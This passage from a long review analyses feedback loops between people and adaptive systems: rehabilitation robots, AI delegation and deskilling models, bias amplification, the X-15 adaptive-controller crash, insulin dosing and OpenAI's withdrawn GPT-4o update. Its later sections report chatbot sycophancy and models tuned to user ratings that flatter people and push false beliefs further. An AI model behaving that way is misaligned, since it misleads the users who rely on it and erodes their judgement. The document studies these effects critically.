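| 0.8 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 2.86 | 5.71 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the robot's assistance does not fade between attempts, it eventually eliminates both the error and the patient's effort. The patient's force fades a little after each attempt, and only an error can restore it. The decline is slow enough to miss in a short session. If both forces start at zero, the patient's force peaks at 3.6 on the fifth attempt, then drops to 2.0 by the twentieth and 0.8 by the fortieth, while the movement keeps improving.

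At the fixed point, the ratio of the robot's force to the patient's is

m/h = [g_R/(1 − f_R)] / [g_H/(1 − f_H)]

With equal response strengths, the patient does more of the work than the robot only if f_R is below f_H, that is, if the robot forgets faster than the patient. If the robot responds twice as strongly to errors, it also has to forget twice as much per attempt. When experimenters set f_R above f_H for unimpaired people walking on a treadmill with a robot, the robot took over the task and the walkers did not learn it.

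The patient in this model slacks because of forgetting, even without trying to save energy. A patient who also dislikes effort would presumably slack sooner. The pair still has a single fixed point, unlike the runaway machine in the theory of two learners, because neither party tries to replace more than the missing force.

*Robotic movement training as an optimization problem* reports a test in which the controller helped one unimpaired person learn to move under unfamiliar forces. The result supports the method but can't establish how quickly stroke patients reduce their effort. Measuring this slacking requires separating the patient's force from the robot's, since good movement could come from the patient's recovery or from the robot doing the work.

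Gradually reducing help partly resolves this ambiguity, because the error returns if the patient can't take over. But steps and reaches normally vary between attempts, and a robot that treats every variation as weakness keeps restoring help the patient doesn't need. To avoid this, the robot can give little weight to errors within the normal range, which adds a dead zone to the loop.

### Pacing memory tasks

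In *Enhancing learning experiences* (2024), Beauchemin, Charland and colleagues used EEG to control how fast a program presented information about constellations. One group learned without adaptation, another with it, and a third with adaptation plus something to motivate them. Adaptation alone made no significant difference to learning, perceived workload or absorption in the task. The third group learned more, but it is unclear whether adaptation contributed, because no group received the motivation without it.

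An assistant can also estimate memory load from mistakes. *Balancing the Mental Load*, presented by van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel in May 2026, describes an experiment that recruited 120 people for a bomb-defusing game. In each of 12 trials, a software agent gave the player a sequence of wires to remember. For a third of the players, the agent added a wire after each correct answer and removed one after two failures in a row.

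This rule oscillates even when the player's memory never changes. Suppose a player always remembers six wires and never seven. After a success at six, the agent moves up to seven. After two failures there, it returns to six, the player succeeds, and the cycle repeats. The player therefore fails two of every three trials. Real memory has no such sharp limit, but the rule still keeps pushing people towards failure.

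For the other players, the agent kept a probability for each possible memory capacity from three to ten items and updated it after every answer. It also modelled capacity as first growing with practice, then falling under stress and fatigue. Van Sinttruije and colleagues found that this approach reduced errors and made the difficulty feel more balanced. A version fitted to data from earlier players was not significantly better than one based on published theory.

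The agent could have achieved a lower error rate without estimating memory well. Its reward function penalised giving too many wires five times as heavily as giving too few, so it would tend to make the task easier when uncertain. The simple rule adds a wire after every success, which makes it easy to beat on error rate. A rule that reduced the number of wires after one failure and increased it only after two successes would be harder to beat.

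### Cues for a disoriented pilot

The state of the task changes much faster in *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* (Mannan and Krishnaswamy, 2025), where a person uses a joystick to balance a simulated pendulum that tends to fall over. The screen shows the pendulum as a rolling circle of dots, half of which jump at random, so the person can tell how fast it is moving but not how far it has tilted. This imitates the disorientation that pilots and astronauts can experience without reliable gravity cues.

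An AI assistant displays arrows to suggest joystick movements. Some of the 26 available assistants learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), and others from recordings of people. An arrow appears only when the tilt exceeds 12° and a separate program estimates the chance of a crash at 80% or more, which creates a dead zone around upright.

In the published recordings of one participant, the oscillations were smaller with the assistant. The participant also stayed stable while leaning away from upright, which is consistent with a system that offers no correction for small tilts. But in this procedure people balance alone first and with help afterwards, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. A fair test would need many people and a control group that repeated the task without arrows.

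The arrows leave the person little time to react. Under the published equation of motion, if the person does nothing, a small tilt doubles in about 0.2 seconds, and a pendulum at rest at 12° reaches the crash limit of 60° in about 0.7 seconds. When an arrow appears at 12°, the person must therefore respond within a fraction of that time to prevent a crash, and a late push could start a new swing in the other direction.

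The AI can also learn from the person, but only between runs. The software records moments when the two disagreed about which way to move, then retrains the assistant in about 30 seconds. The oscillations during a run therefore involve a person and a fixed assistant, while the two adapt to each other in a slower loop from one run to the next.

### Noise, delay and independent checks

The balance system has the most accurate measurements because its software has access to the pendulum's exact angle and speed. Only the crash risk is an estimate, and researchers can check it against crashes in unassisted runs. A training robot can also measure movement precisely, but it needs a separate measurement of the patient's effort. The memory agent receives only whether the player's answer was right or wrong, and its designers allowed for a 10% chance that this result would be misleading. They compared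 the agent's results with players' ratings of difficulty, but those ratings don't measure memory capacity.

EEG is the hardest signal to interpret. Beauchemin and colleagues note that outside interference and the user's movements distort scalp recordings. In the joystick experiments, people move more in manual mode. If muscle activity leaked into the beta band, the index would rise whenever people steered, and the loop would pass the switching test without measuring engagement.

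Prinzel and colleagues did have a partly independent check. Participants counted occasional high tones while tracking, and the researchers measured the P300, a brain response that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds or more after a notable event and usually shrinks when another task takes up attention. In the group whose own EEG drove the switching, the P300 averaged 4.4 under negative feedback and 1.8 under positive feedback. In the other two groups, it stayed between 2.0 and 2.2. The first group also counted more of the tones correctly under negative feedback. These results support the claim that the loop reduced workload on average, but they don't show whether the index was right at any particular switch.

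Such a check would have to sample the person's state just before each switch and compare it with the index. Even if the index is correct, averaging over 20 seconds delays the system's response. That is reasonable for tracking boredom that builds up over minutes, but an emergency could begin and end before the average moved far enough to trigger help.

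## Slow loops through skill, reliance and belief

An assistant can affect its user's skill, trust and beliefs, which change over weeks or years, whereas a brain-activity index can change within a minute. Someone who hands more work to a chatbot practises less, so the next task looks harder and the chatbot more attractive. This loop lowers the person's ability, unlike the slacking described in the previous section, which lowers their effort within a session.

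Three papers from 2026 model versions of the loop with equations, but none fits its equations to the behaviour of people who use AI.

### Skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a learner who faces a steady supply of similar tasks. Skill θ runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks the learner delegates to an AI of skill θ_a:

θ′ = θ(1 − θ)·[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δ·p·θ]

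p′ = κ·p(1 − p)·[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the first bracket, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the skill gained from practice, which is large when the learner does most tasks alone and has much left to learn. The other term is the skill lost through disuse, with its strength set by Δ. The second bracket compares the learner's loss, (1 − θ)², with the AI's. Delegation rises while the AI does better and falls while the learner does better, at a speed set by κ. The factors in front of the brackets keep p and θ between 0 and 1.

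If the learner always delegates the same share p of tasks, skill has one stable level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2 and a third of the tasks delegated, that level is 0.5. If delegation instead responds to performance, the system has two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation.

A saddle lies between the two stable states, at θ = θ_a and p = (1 − θ_a)/(1 − θ_a + Δθ_a). It is a fixed point that some paths approach but nearly all eventually leave. The few paths that end there form the basin boundary, a curve that separates the starting points leading to one stable state from those leading to the other. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this curve never falls as skill rises, so a weaker learner can safely delegate no more than a stronger one.

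With their default values (θ_a = 0.5, κ = 3, Δ = 2), the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 0.33. For a learner with a skill of 0.4, solving the equations numerically gives a boundary at a delegation of about 0.24. The table follows two such learners, one on each side of the boundary, and a third who never uses AI.

| Time | Skill, starting at 20% delegation | Delegation | Skill, starting at 30% delegation | Delegation | Skill without AI |
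|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

At first, both AI users delegate more and improve. The one who started at 20% catches up with the AI at about time 2 and then has a reason to delegate less. The other gets only a little above 0.43 before getting worse from lack of practice.

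This is hard to see in the second learner's results for a long time. At the start, delegating 30% of the tasks lowers the average loss from 0.36 to 0.33. The learner without AI becomes more skilled than the AI after 0.74 units of time, and from then on the AI user does worse than they would have alone. But at time 10 the submitted work has a loss of 0.25, which is lower than at the start. If the AI became unavailable, the loss would jump to 0.79.

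A more capable AI lowers the boundary. At θ_a = 0.8 the saddle moves to a delegation of 0.11. The boundary can't be higher than that at a lower skill, so both AI users in the table now end with no skill. A perceived penalty on delegation raises the boundary. With a penalty of 0.11 per delegated task, the boundary at a skill of 0.4 rises from 0.24 to 0.43, and both users recover.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that skill and delegation can't oscillate forever. More delegation lowers skill and lower skill raises delegation, so a deviation in either one returns around the loop with the same sign. The system isn't chaotic either, because learners who start on the same side of the boundary always end in the same place. Learners who start very close together can end far apart, but only if they start on opposite sides of the boundary.

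The high-skill state depends on the generous assumption that practice eventually takes everyone to perfect skill, and so past any imperfect AI. If people's skill instead leveled off below the AI's, as it does in chess, delegation would grow from any starting level above zero, and the high-skill state would no longer be stable. Huang and Vishnoi relax other assumptions, mostly in simulations. For example, if people also learn from reading the AI's output, the low-skill state rises above zero but doesn't disappear.

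### Offloading across a society

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the retraining of models to the loop. Their variables are human cognition H, the quality of shared data Q and model capability M, and u is the share of thinking that people offload to AI:

H′ = a(1 − u) − b·u·H + r_H

Q′ = c·H − d·A + r_Q

M′ = e·Q − f·S + r_M

Wu and colleagues set A, the amount of AI-generated content, to α·u·M. This content adds noise S = β·A to training. The r terms stand for outside help such as education and data curation. Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. All three variables can grow together, they can settle at a fragile equilibrium, or cognition and data quality can decline while the model settles at a low-diversity state. The paper reports that the good equilibrium becomes unstable at a critical level of offloading.

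The published equations don't support that threshold. With u held constant, the system is linear and has exactly one fixed point for any u above zero, and that point is always stable. Human cognition settles at (a(1 − u) + r_H)/(b·u). If a = b = 1 and r_H = 0, this value falls steeply but smoothly, from 4 at u = 0.2 to 1 at u = 0.5 and 0.25 at u = 0.8.

Wu and colleagues set the threshold at the value of u where steady-state data quality changes most sharply in their simulation. But in these equations, steady-state quality depends on u only through 1/u, so the sharpest change is always at the lowest u plotted. A simulation that stopped before cognition settled could still show a sharp change elsewhere, because cognition takes longest to settle when u is small.

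The equations also don't close the feedback loop through the human. The diagram has an arrow from model capability to human cognition, but M and Q don't appear in the equation for H. People in the model don't offload more when the AI improves or when their own ability falls. The fixed-delegation case of the previous model also lacks this response, which is why both have a single stable state. A real threshold would need something like a rule for how u changes.

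This leaves a closed loop between data and models. A more capable model produces more content, which lowers data quality, which in turn limits the model's capability. This negative feedback produces damped oscillation when offloading is low.

### A cycle of 31.5 years

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, start from a standard way of describing how abilities change with age. Fluid intelligence X is reasoning about new problems, and crystallized intelligence Y is accumulated knowledge. AI alters how strongly each affects itself and the other:

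X′ = μ_x + (β_x + ω_x·s)·X + (γ_xy + ω_xy·s)·Y

Y′ = μ_y + (β_y + ω_y·s)·Y + (γ_yx + ω_yx·s)·X

The strength of AI's influence, s, rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as machine capability grows relative to human capability. The four ω terms set the direction and maximum size of each effect. Machine capability adjusts quickly to a ceiling that depends partly on X and Y, which closes the loop.

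Without AI, both β terms are negative and both γ terms are positive, so each ability fades by itself and supports the other. The pair settles at 87.7 for fluid and 104.5 for crystallized intelligence, on an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Because the two abilities support each other, they return to this point without oscillating. Small AI effects move the point up or down. For example, if AI weakens fluid reasoning but helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, the second effect must be about 1.9 times the first in proportional terms for both abilities to end above the baseline.

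Larger effects can remove the stable point. Jolakoski and colleagues find that this happens when AI, at full strength, would more than cancel reasoning's contribution to knowledge. As machine capability increases, a stable and an unstable fixed point approach each other, merge and vanish. Recovery from small disturbances slows before they merge. At a quarter of the distance from the merger, recovery is roughly half as fast. In principle, researchers could look for this slowing as a warning.

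A cycle requires a more unusual combination of two effects. First, AI has to reverse the effect of knowledge on reasoning, so that people who know more reason less. Reasoning then builds knowledge while knowledge suppresses reasoning, which creates the opposing feedback needed for oscillation. Second, AI has to weaken the tendency of fluid reasoning to return to its usual level. When ω_x reaches 2.003 times the size of β_x, the fixed point loses stability in a Hopf bifurcation and a limit cycle appears. At 2.030 times, one cycle takes 31.5 years.

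Jolakoski and colleagues call this regime a "structural possibility within the model", and their numbers support that caution. Fluid intelligence ranges from 8.6 to 42.6 during the cycle, so even its peak is nearly four standard deviations below the adult average. The reversal also requires s to exceed 0.26, but s is 0.08 at their benchmark for current AI with human abilities at the baseline.

| Model | Taken from data | Chosen by the modellers | Long-run behaviour |
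|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | Nothing | AI skill, rate of skill loss, speed of delegation | Two stable states |
| Wu and colleagues | Nothing | All coefficients and the level of offloading | One stable state for each level of offloading |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Benchmark scores of a frontier AI model | The human baseline and all four AI effects | One stable state, none, or a cycle |

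Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their parameters from records of delegated and independent tasks, but they demonstrate the method on an invented dataset. Jolakoski and colleagues chose a human baseline that fits plausible scores at ages 20 and 60, which they say aren't population estimates. The AI effects are the least certain part of their model, and they determine whether it produces decline, improvement or cycling.

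### Skill after the help stops

The best-known randomised trial involved nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. As Jolakoski and colleagues recount, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better in mathematics practice than students without it, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students who used a version of the tutor with safeguards did even better in practice and did not score significantly lower on the exam. So the harm came from how the students used the help, which a designer could change.

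The delegation model predicts this pattern for its second learner, but so do many other models. Students who practise less learn less, whether or not relying on help leads them to rely on it more later. The trial measured the first half of the loop, the effect of help on skill, but not whether the weaker students went on to ask for more help.

Studies of people who already had the skill are rarer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so this looks like a loss of skill. But the study wasn't randomised, and a change in patients or workload over the same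 months could account for part of the drop.

Writing studies have tried to observe the loss as it happens. Jolakoski and colleagues describe a study in which Kosmyna and colleagues followed 54 adults through three essay sessions over four months. Those who wrote with a language model remembered fewer quotations from their own essays, and their EEG recordings showed weaker connectivity during the task. Only 18 people returned for a session in which they switched conditions, so the study provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

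An assistant might avoid the problem by choosing when to help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) at Harvard tested this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used records of earlier participants to learn policies that decide what kind of support a person gets with each decision, then tested the policies on 316 people in one experiment and 964 in another. The policies trained for accuracy improved it, but those trained to help people learn succeeded only some of the time. Accuracy can be measured after every decision, while learning can be measured only later, when people work without help, so there is much less feedback for training a policy to improve learning.

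### Bias that returns amplified

A feedback loop can form through a user's judgement even if the user loses no skill. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether the average expression in a set of faces was happier or sadder. They leaned slightly towards "sad", and a neural network trained on their answers leaned further the same way. New participants who saw the network's answers then became more biased than they had been at the start. The bias did not build up in this way when people saw other people's answers instead.

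Such a loop could compound a small bias. Suppose people have a bias of 2 percentage points, a network that learns from them triples it to 6, and the next people move a quarter of the way towards the network's bias, from 2 points to 3. If another network learned from these people and the cycle repeated, their bias would grow to 4.5 points, then 6.75, and so on until it hit a limit. In general, if the network multiplies a bias by A and people close a share s of the gap, each pass multiplies the bias by 1 + s(A − 1), so the bias grows whenever A is above 1 and s is above 0.

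The calculation leaves out correction from other sources. If people learn that they were wrong and lose more than a third of their bias between passes, the multiplier in the example falls below 1 and the bias fades. The experiment followed the bias only once around the loop, from people to a machine and back to people, so it supports the claim of amplification but doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing or fade over repeated passes. If the same network amplified a different group's bias, the influence would be one-way, however strong, unless that group's answers trained the network's successor.

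### Agreement as false evidence

Chatbots often agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Agreement can strengthen a false belief if the user takes it as evidence. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, but it actually endorses nearly every claim the user already leans towards. Given what the user thinks, each endorsement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by four.

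A user who starts 60% sure of a claim has odds of 3 to 2. One endorsement from the chatbot raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%, and a second raises them to 24 to 1, or 96%. Another user starts 40% sure. The chatbot agrees that the claim is doubtful, and after two conversations this user is 4% sure. The loop is bistable, with a boundary at 50%, and whether the claim is true does not affect where either user ends up.

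A user who knew that the chatbot agrees with everything would ignore its agreement and stay at 60%, but real users know less than that. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, 2026) simulated a user who weighs evidence perfectly and found that false beliefs can still spiral. Warning the simulated user about sycophancy did not eliminate the problem. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts did not eliminate it either, since a chatbot can mislead by selecting true ones.

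The first step of the spiral occurs in people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, which would continue the spiral. But each person took part in a short experiment, so the study has no data on later rounds. A disagreement with a friend also differs from a delusion because it often has no clear right answer.

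### User ratings as a sensor

User ratings are the easiest data to collect for a developer who wants to detect these slow loops. But they are misleading if people also rate an assistant for being pleasant, because the loop then settles where ratings are highest instead of where people benefit most.

Suppose a chatbot's level of agreement, a, runs from 0 to 1, and the benefit to users is −(a − 0.4)², which is greatest at a = 0.4. If users' ratings equal the benefit plus 0.4a, they are greatest at a = 0.6. A developer who adjusts the chatbot to raise its ratings will move it smoothly from 0.4 to 0.6 and stop there. The loop is stable, and the ratings rise throughout, although the benefit falls. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

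Ratings from a writing program fit this concern. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) examines prompts that guide people as they write about gratitude. Among the 110 people who rated at least one prompt, those who liked more prompts also reported a better experience, with a correlation of 0.33. Liking more prompts was not significantly related to how much control people felt over the writing, or to changes in their well-being. This may be partly because people liked about 87% of the prompts they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish helpful prompts from unhelpful ones. The figures also exclude people who rated nothing.

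Users may also rate an AI higher when it writes more. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. One version, the Supportive Agent, withheld content about the task, and students rated it less helpful than the Cognitive Agent in every session. The estimated gap was large, at 1.57 standard deviations, but had a wide margin of error (0.48 to 2.66). Within each team, ratings were higher in sessions when the agent wrote more. A program that learned from these ratings would learn to write more and stop withholding task content, even if withholding it made the students think.

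The same study gives some evidence against a slow build-up of trust. Students' trust in AI before the study predicted neither their helpfulness ratings nor how those ratings changed, and earlier impressions did not carry forward once the analysis accounted for the agent's current behaviour. If reliance worked the same way, it would depend little on past experience, and a bad week could undo it. But helpfulness ratings don't measure reliance, and someone can judge an assistant afresh each week while forgetting how to do the work themselves.

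The quality of the finished work is also a poor warning sign. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave writers feedback from assistants with four personas, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. Writing improved by 0.34 points on a five-point scale with the objective assistant and by 0.24 with the most sycophantic one. Differences between personas were not significant after adjusting for the task and the quality of the first draft (p = 0.96). The estimates are uncertain, so a small effect remains possible. If flattery harms writers' judgement, a developer who looked only at the texts from such a session would be unlikely to notice.

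A task done without help is a more informative sensor of skill. Huang and Vishnoi point out that nobody can estimate a learner's skill from submitted work if the learner chooses which tasks to delegate, since people may keep the easy ones. They recommend making the AI unavailable on randomly chosen tasks. Ratings are presumably more popular because these tasks interrupt the user.

### Drift or two stable states

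The data don't yet show two stable states, nor do they clearly show gradual drift. The Turkish trial found a difference between groups at a single exam, which can't show how that difference developed over time. The Polish comparison has measurements from before and after, which fit a gradual decline and a single drop to a new level equally well. In the experiments on bias and belief, people moved in the direction that a runaway or bistable loop requires, but the experiments ended before showing whether they would keep moving or settle.

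An experiment can distinguish bistability from drift by randomly assigning people of equal skill to start with more or less help, then letting everyone choose how much to use. If there is only one stable state, the groups eventually come back together. If there are two, and the groups start on opposite sides of the boundary between them, they keep moving apart after the assigned difference ends. The test therefore needs several measurements of unaided skill and voluntary reliance, most of them taken after that point.

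The delegation model gives a rough estimate of how long this would take. Its unit of time has no fixed length, so suppose that four months of ordinary practice raise a student's skill from 0.40 to 0.63, as two units do in the table. The two groups of AI users would then differ in skill by 0.07 after four months, 0.23 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. If scores on the unaided tasks have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting the four-month difference takes about 130 students per group. That difference alone would not show which of the two explanations is right, because a group that starts with more help can fall behind at first and later catch up.

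The system changes more slowly near the boundary. With the same figures, a small deviation from the saddle doubles about every four months, so two groups that start just either side of the boundary could look almost identical for most of a school year. A one-term study could therefore miss bistability, but a two-year study could detect it if the model's speeds are roughly right. A study of adults with established skills would have to run longer, because those skills may fade more slowly.

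No practical study could test the 31.5-year cycle directly. One cycle would last about eight times as long as ChatGPT has been public, and the AI systems would change many times along the way. But researchers could test the cycle's underlying assumption within a few years, by measuring whether more knowledgeable people become worse at reasoning without help as they use AI more.

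## Records of oscillation and correction in deployed systems

No experiment has followed the slow loops long enough to show whether they settle. Deployed systems run longer, and when one fails badly, the people responsible sometimes publish enough detail to reconstruct the loop. The cases below come from aircraft, where corrections take effect over seconds, insulin pumps, where they take hours, and a chatbot, where they took days.

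### A controller that looked for its own oscillation

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that could climb above nearly all of the atmosphere. At that height its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, but they quickly regained their effect on the way down. In the worked model's terms, the effect of each unit of correction, b, rose steeply during descent, so no single correction strength η suited the whole flight.

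The third X-15 carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted η in flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation, and the controller moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference between that rate and the measured one. To find how much gain the loop could tolerate, the controller raised its gain until a small limit cycle began, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reports that the controller monitored oscillations at around half a cycle per second.

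This worked well in thin air, where pilots rated the adaptive controller above the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s. But the controller could misclassify turbulence, electrical noise or busy stick movements as an oscillation and lower the gain. Pilots could therefore reduce the gain unintentionally through their own stick movements, sometimes just when they needed it.

The opposite mistake, missing a real oscillation, was more dangerous. Suppose the electronics cap the signal at 15, and a large command holds it around 20 while it oscillates between 18 and 22. The capped signal is a constant 15, so the controller detects no oscillation and raises the gain, which makes the hidden oscillation larger. NASA describes this mechanism, though the numbers here are invented. On two flights, this mistake left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll. One of these incidents began with a modest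 pitch command and some roll.

Once the oscillation was large, the tail surfaces' speed limit of 26° a second kept it going. At half a cycle per second, a surface with that limit can exactly follow swings of up to 8° either side. If the command swings 20° either side, the surface swings only 13° and runs 0.27 seconds late. This is the extra lag that causes the Category II oscillations described earlier. Pitch and roll also shared the same surfaces, so a surface at its limit in one axis had no speed left for the other.

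Slack in the mechanical linkages also interfered with the gain adjustment. The gain rose to its maximum at high altitude and should have dropped as the air thickened. But the slack absorbed small corrections, so no oscillation appeared and the gain stayed high until a larger disturbance took up the slack. Engineers had found this problem on a ground simulator before the first flight. They made the gain fall faster once shaking began and slowed the servos that drove the control surfaces. These changes stopped most of the shaking in the pilot's controls but did not remove the slack.

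### The last flight of the third X-15

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives the times of the main events.

| Time after release (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
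| 2:21 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The adaptive controller enters a limit cycle |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Seven seconds after Adams recovered from the spin, the limit cycle began, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed. NASA attributes the break-up to the loss of damping and control, which let the swings left over from the spin continue until the forces exceeded what the structure could withstand. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destructive loads to the oscillating surfaces. In both accounts, the controller made it impossible to recover from a dive that began with other failures.

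This oscillation could continue without input from the pilot because the loop ran through the electronics, the tail surfaces and the motion of the aircraft. Adams, the pilot, left the controller on when he switched to manual control. He should have disengaged it, and Barshi and colleagues think that doing so would probably have prevented the limit cycle. They also list the controller's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss of control to interacting failures in the power supply, instruments and flight controls.

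The corrections that followed focused on pilots and control room staff. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that NASA installed an attitude display in the control room, and that investigators recommended adding a heading display there and screening future pilots for vertigo. The only X-15 with the adaptive controller had been lost, so nobody flew an X-15 with a repaired version of the controller.

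Dydek and colleagues designed a controller that calculates how much of its error comes from control surfaces at their limits, subtracts that part and adapts only to the rest, so saturation does not distort its adaptation. In simulation, it completed a manoeuvre in which a reconstruction of the MH-96 failed. Their conclusion that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller is too strong. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, a value they assumed, and did not simulate a pilot with misleading instruments.

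### An oscillation that ran through the pilot

The test pilot Lars Rådeström survived two crashes in the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter with electronic controls. A prototype crashed on landing in 1989, and another Gripen crashed during a display over Stockholm in 1993. In the Stockholm crash, he made large, rapid stick movements, and the control surfaces reached their top speed. The aircraft's response fell behind the stick, so his next corrections came at the wrong time. The pilot was part of this loop, unlike in the X-15's final limit cycle.

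Saab, the manufacturer, changed the flight control software so that a surface moving at its top speed reverses as soon as the command does. With an ordinary speed limit, the surface keeps moving in the old direction until its position matches the command, which causes the 0.27-second lag in the X-15 example. After the change, the surface still moves less than the pilot commands, but it moves nearly in time with the stick.

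### Insulin that is still working

Automated insulin delivery uses an algorithm to connect a glucose sensor and an insulin pump for people with diabetes who depend on insulin. The sensor typically reports every five minutes, but rapid-acting insulin delivered under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps lowering glucose for several hours. An algorithm that responded only to the latest reading would keep adding insulin while earlier doses were still working.

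The standard protection is to subtract insulin on board, the insulin already given that has not yet acted, from each new dose. As a simplified example, suppose glucose is 240 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 in four equal hourly steps. Both algorithms below check glucose once an hour and can't remove insulin already given.

| Hour | Glucose, latest reading only | Dose | Glucose, subtracting active insulin | Dose |
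|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 3.00 | 240 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 210 | 2.25 | 210 | 0 |
| 2 | 158 | 0.94 | 180 | 0 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 4 | 34 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

At hour 1, the second algorithm calculates that a glucose reading of 210 requires 2.25 units of insulin and that 2.25 of the original 3 units have yet to act, so it gives no more, and glucose reaches the target. The first algorithm gives twice as much insulin in total and causes a dangerous low. The user would have to eat sugar to stop the fall, which could raise glucose again and trigger more doses.

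Subtracting active insulin is a form of prediction, so it depends on an accurate model. If the algorithm assumes that insulin acts for three hours when it acts for four, it gives small extra doses at hours 1, 2 and 3, and glucose ends at about 87. A larger error, or a meal absorbed late, would do more damage.

A slower loop adjusts the algorithm to the person. The Omnipod 5, a commercial system, re-estimates the user's daily insulin needs each time the user replaces the pump, about every three days. That interval is roughly 18 times as long as the four-hour insulin action in the example, so most doses have stopped acting before the next revision. This is an example of the timescale separation described in the theory of two learners.

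The user can still interfere with both loops. Some people who find the system too cautious enter carbohydrates they don't intend to eat so that the pump delivers a larger dose. If the system bases its next estimate on the insulin it has delivered, that dose also raises the estimate. The algorithm could then become more aggressive and cause lows, after which the user might eat more or switch the automation off. Such a cycle would take days or weeks, and a study could detect it only by recording the user's overrides as well as the glucose readings.

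The usual summary of glucose control is the percentage of time spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL. This measure detects oscillation poorly, since someone whose glucose swung between 80 and 170 all day would score 100%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the chatbot update that it withdrew for being too flattering. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and attributes the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains how that feedback entered training.

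OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not report in either account how much each change contributed.

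Before release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. This test was not independent of the training, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had trained the model to raise. A model that had learned to please its raters would probably pass. The automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

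The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the reversal was complete after about five.

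That timeline shows how fast people at OpenAI noticed and intervened. The retraining loop is slower. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. The accounts don't give the age of the ratings used for training, so the full delay from a user's click to a changed model is unknown.

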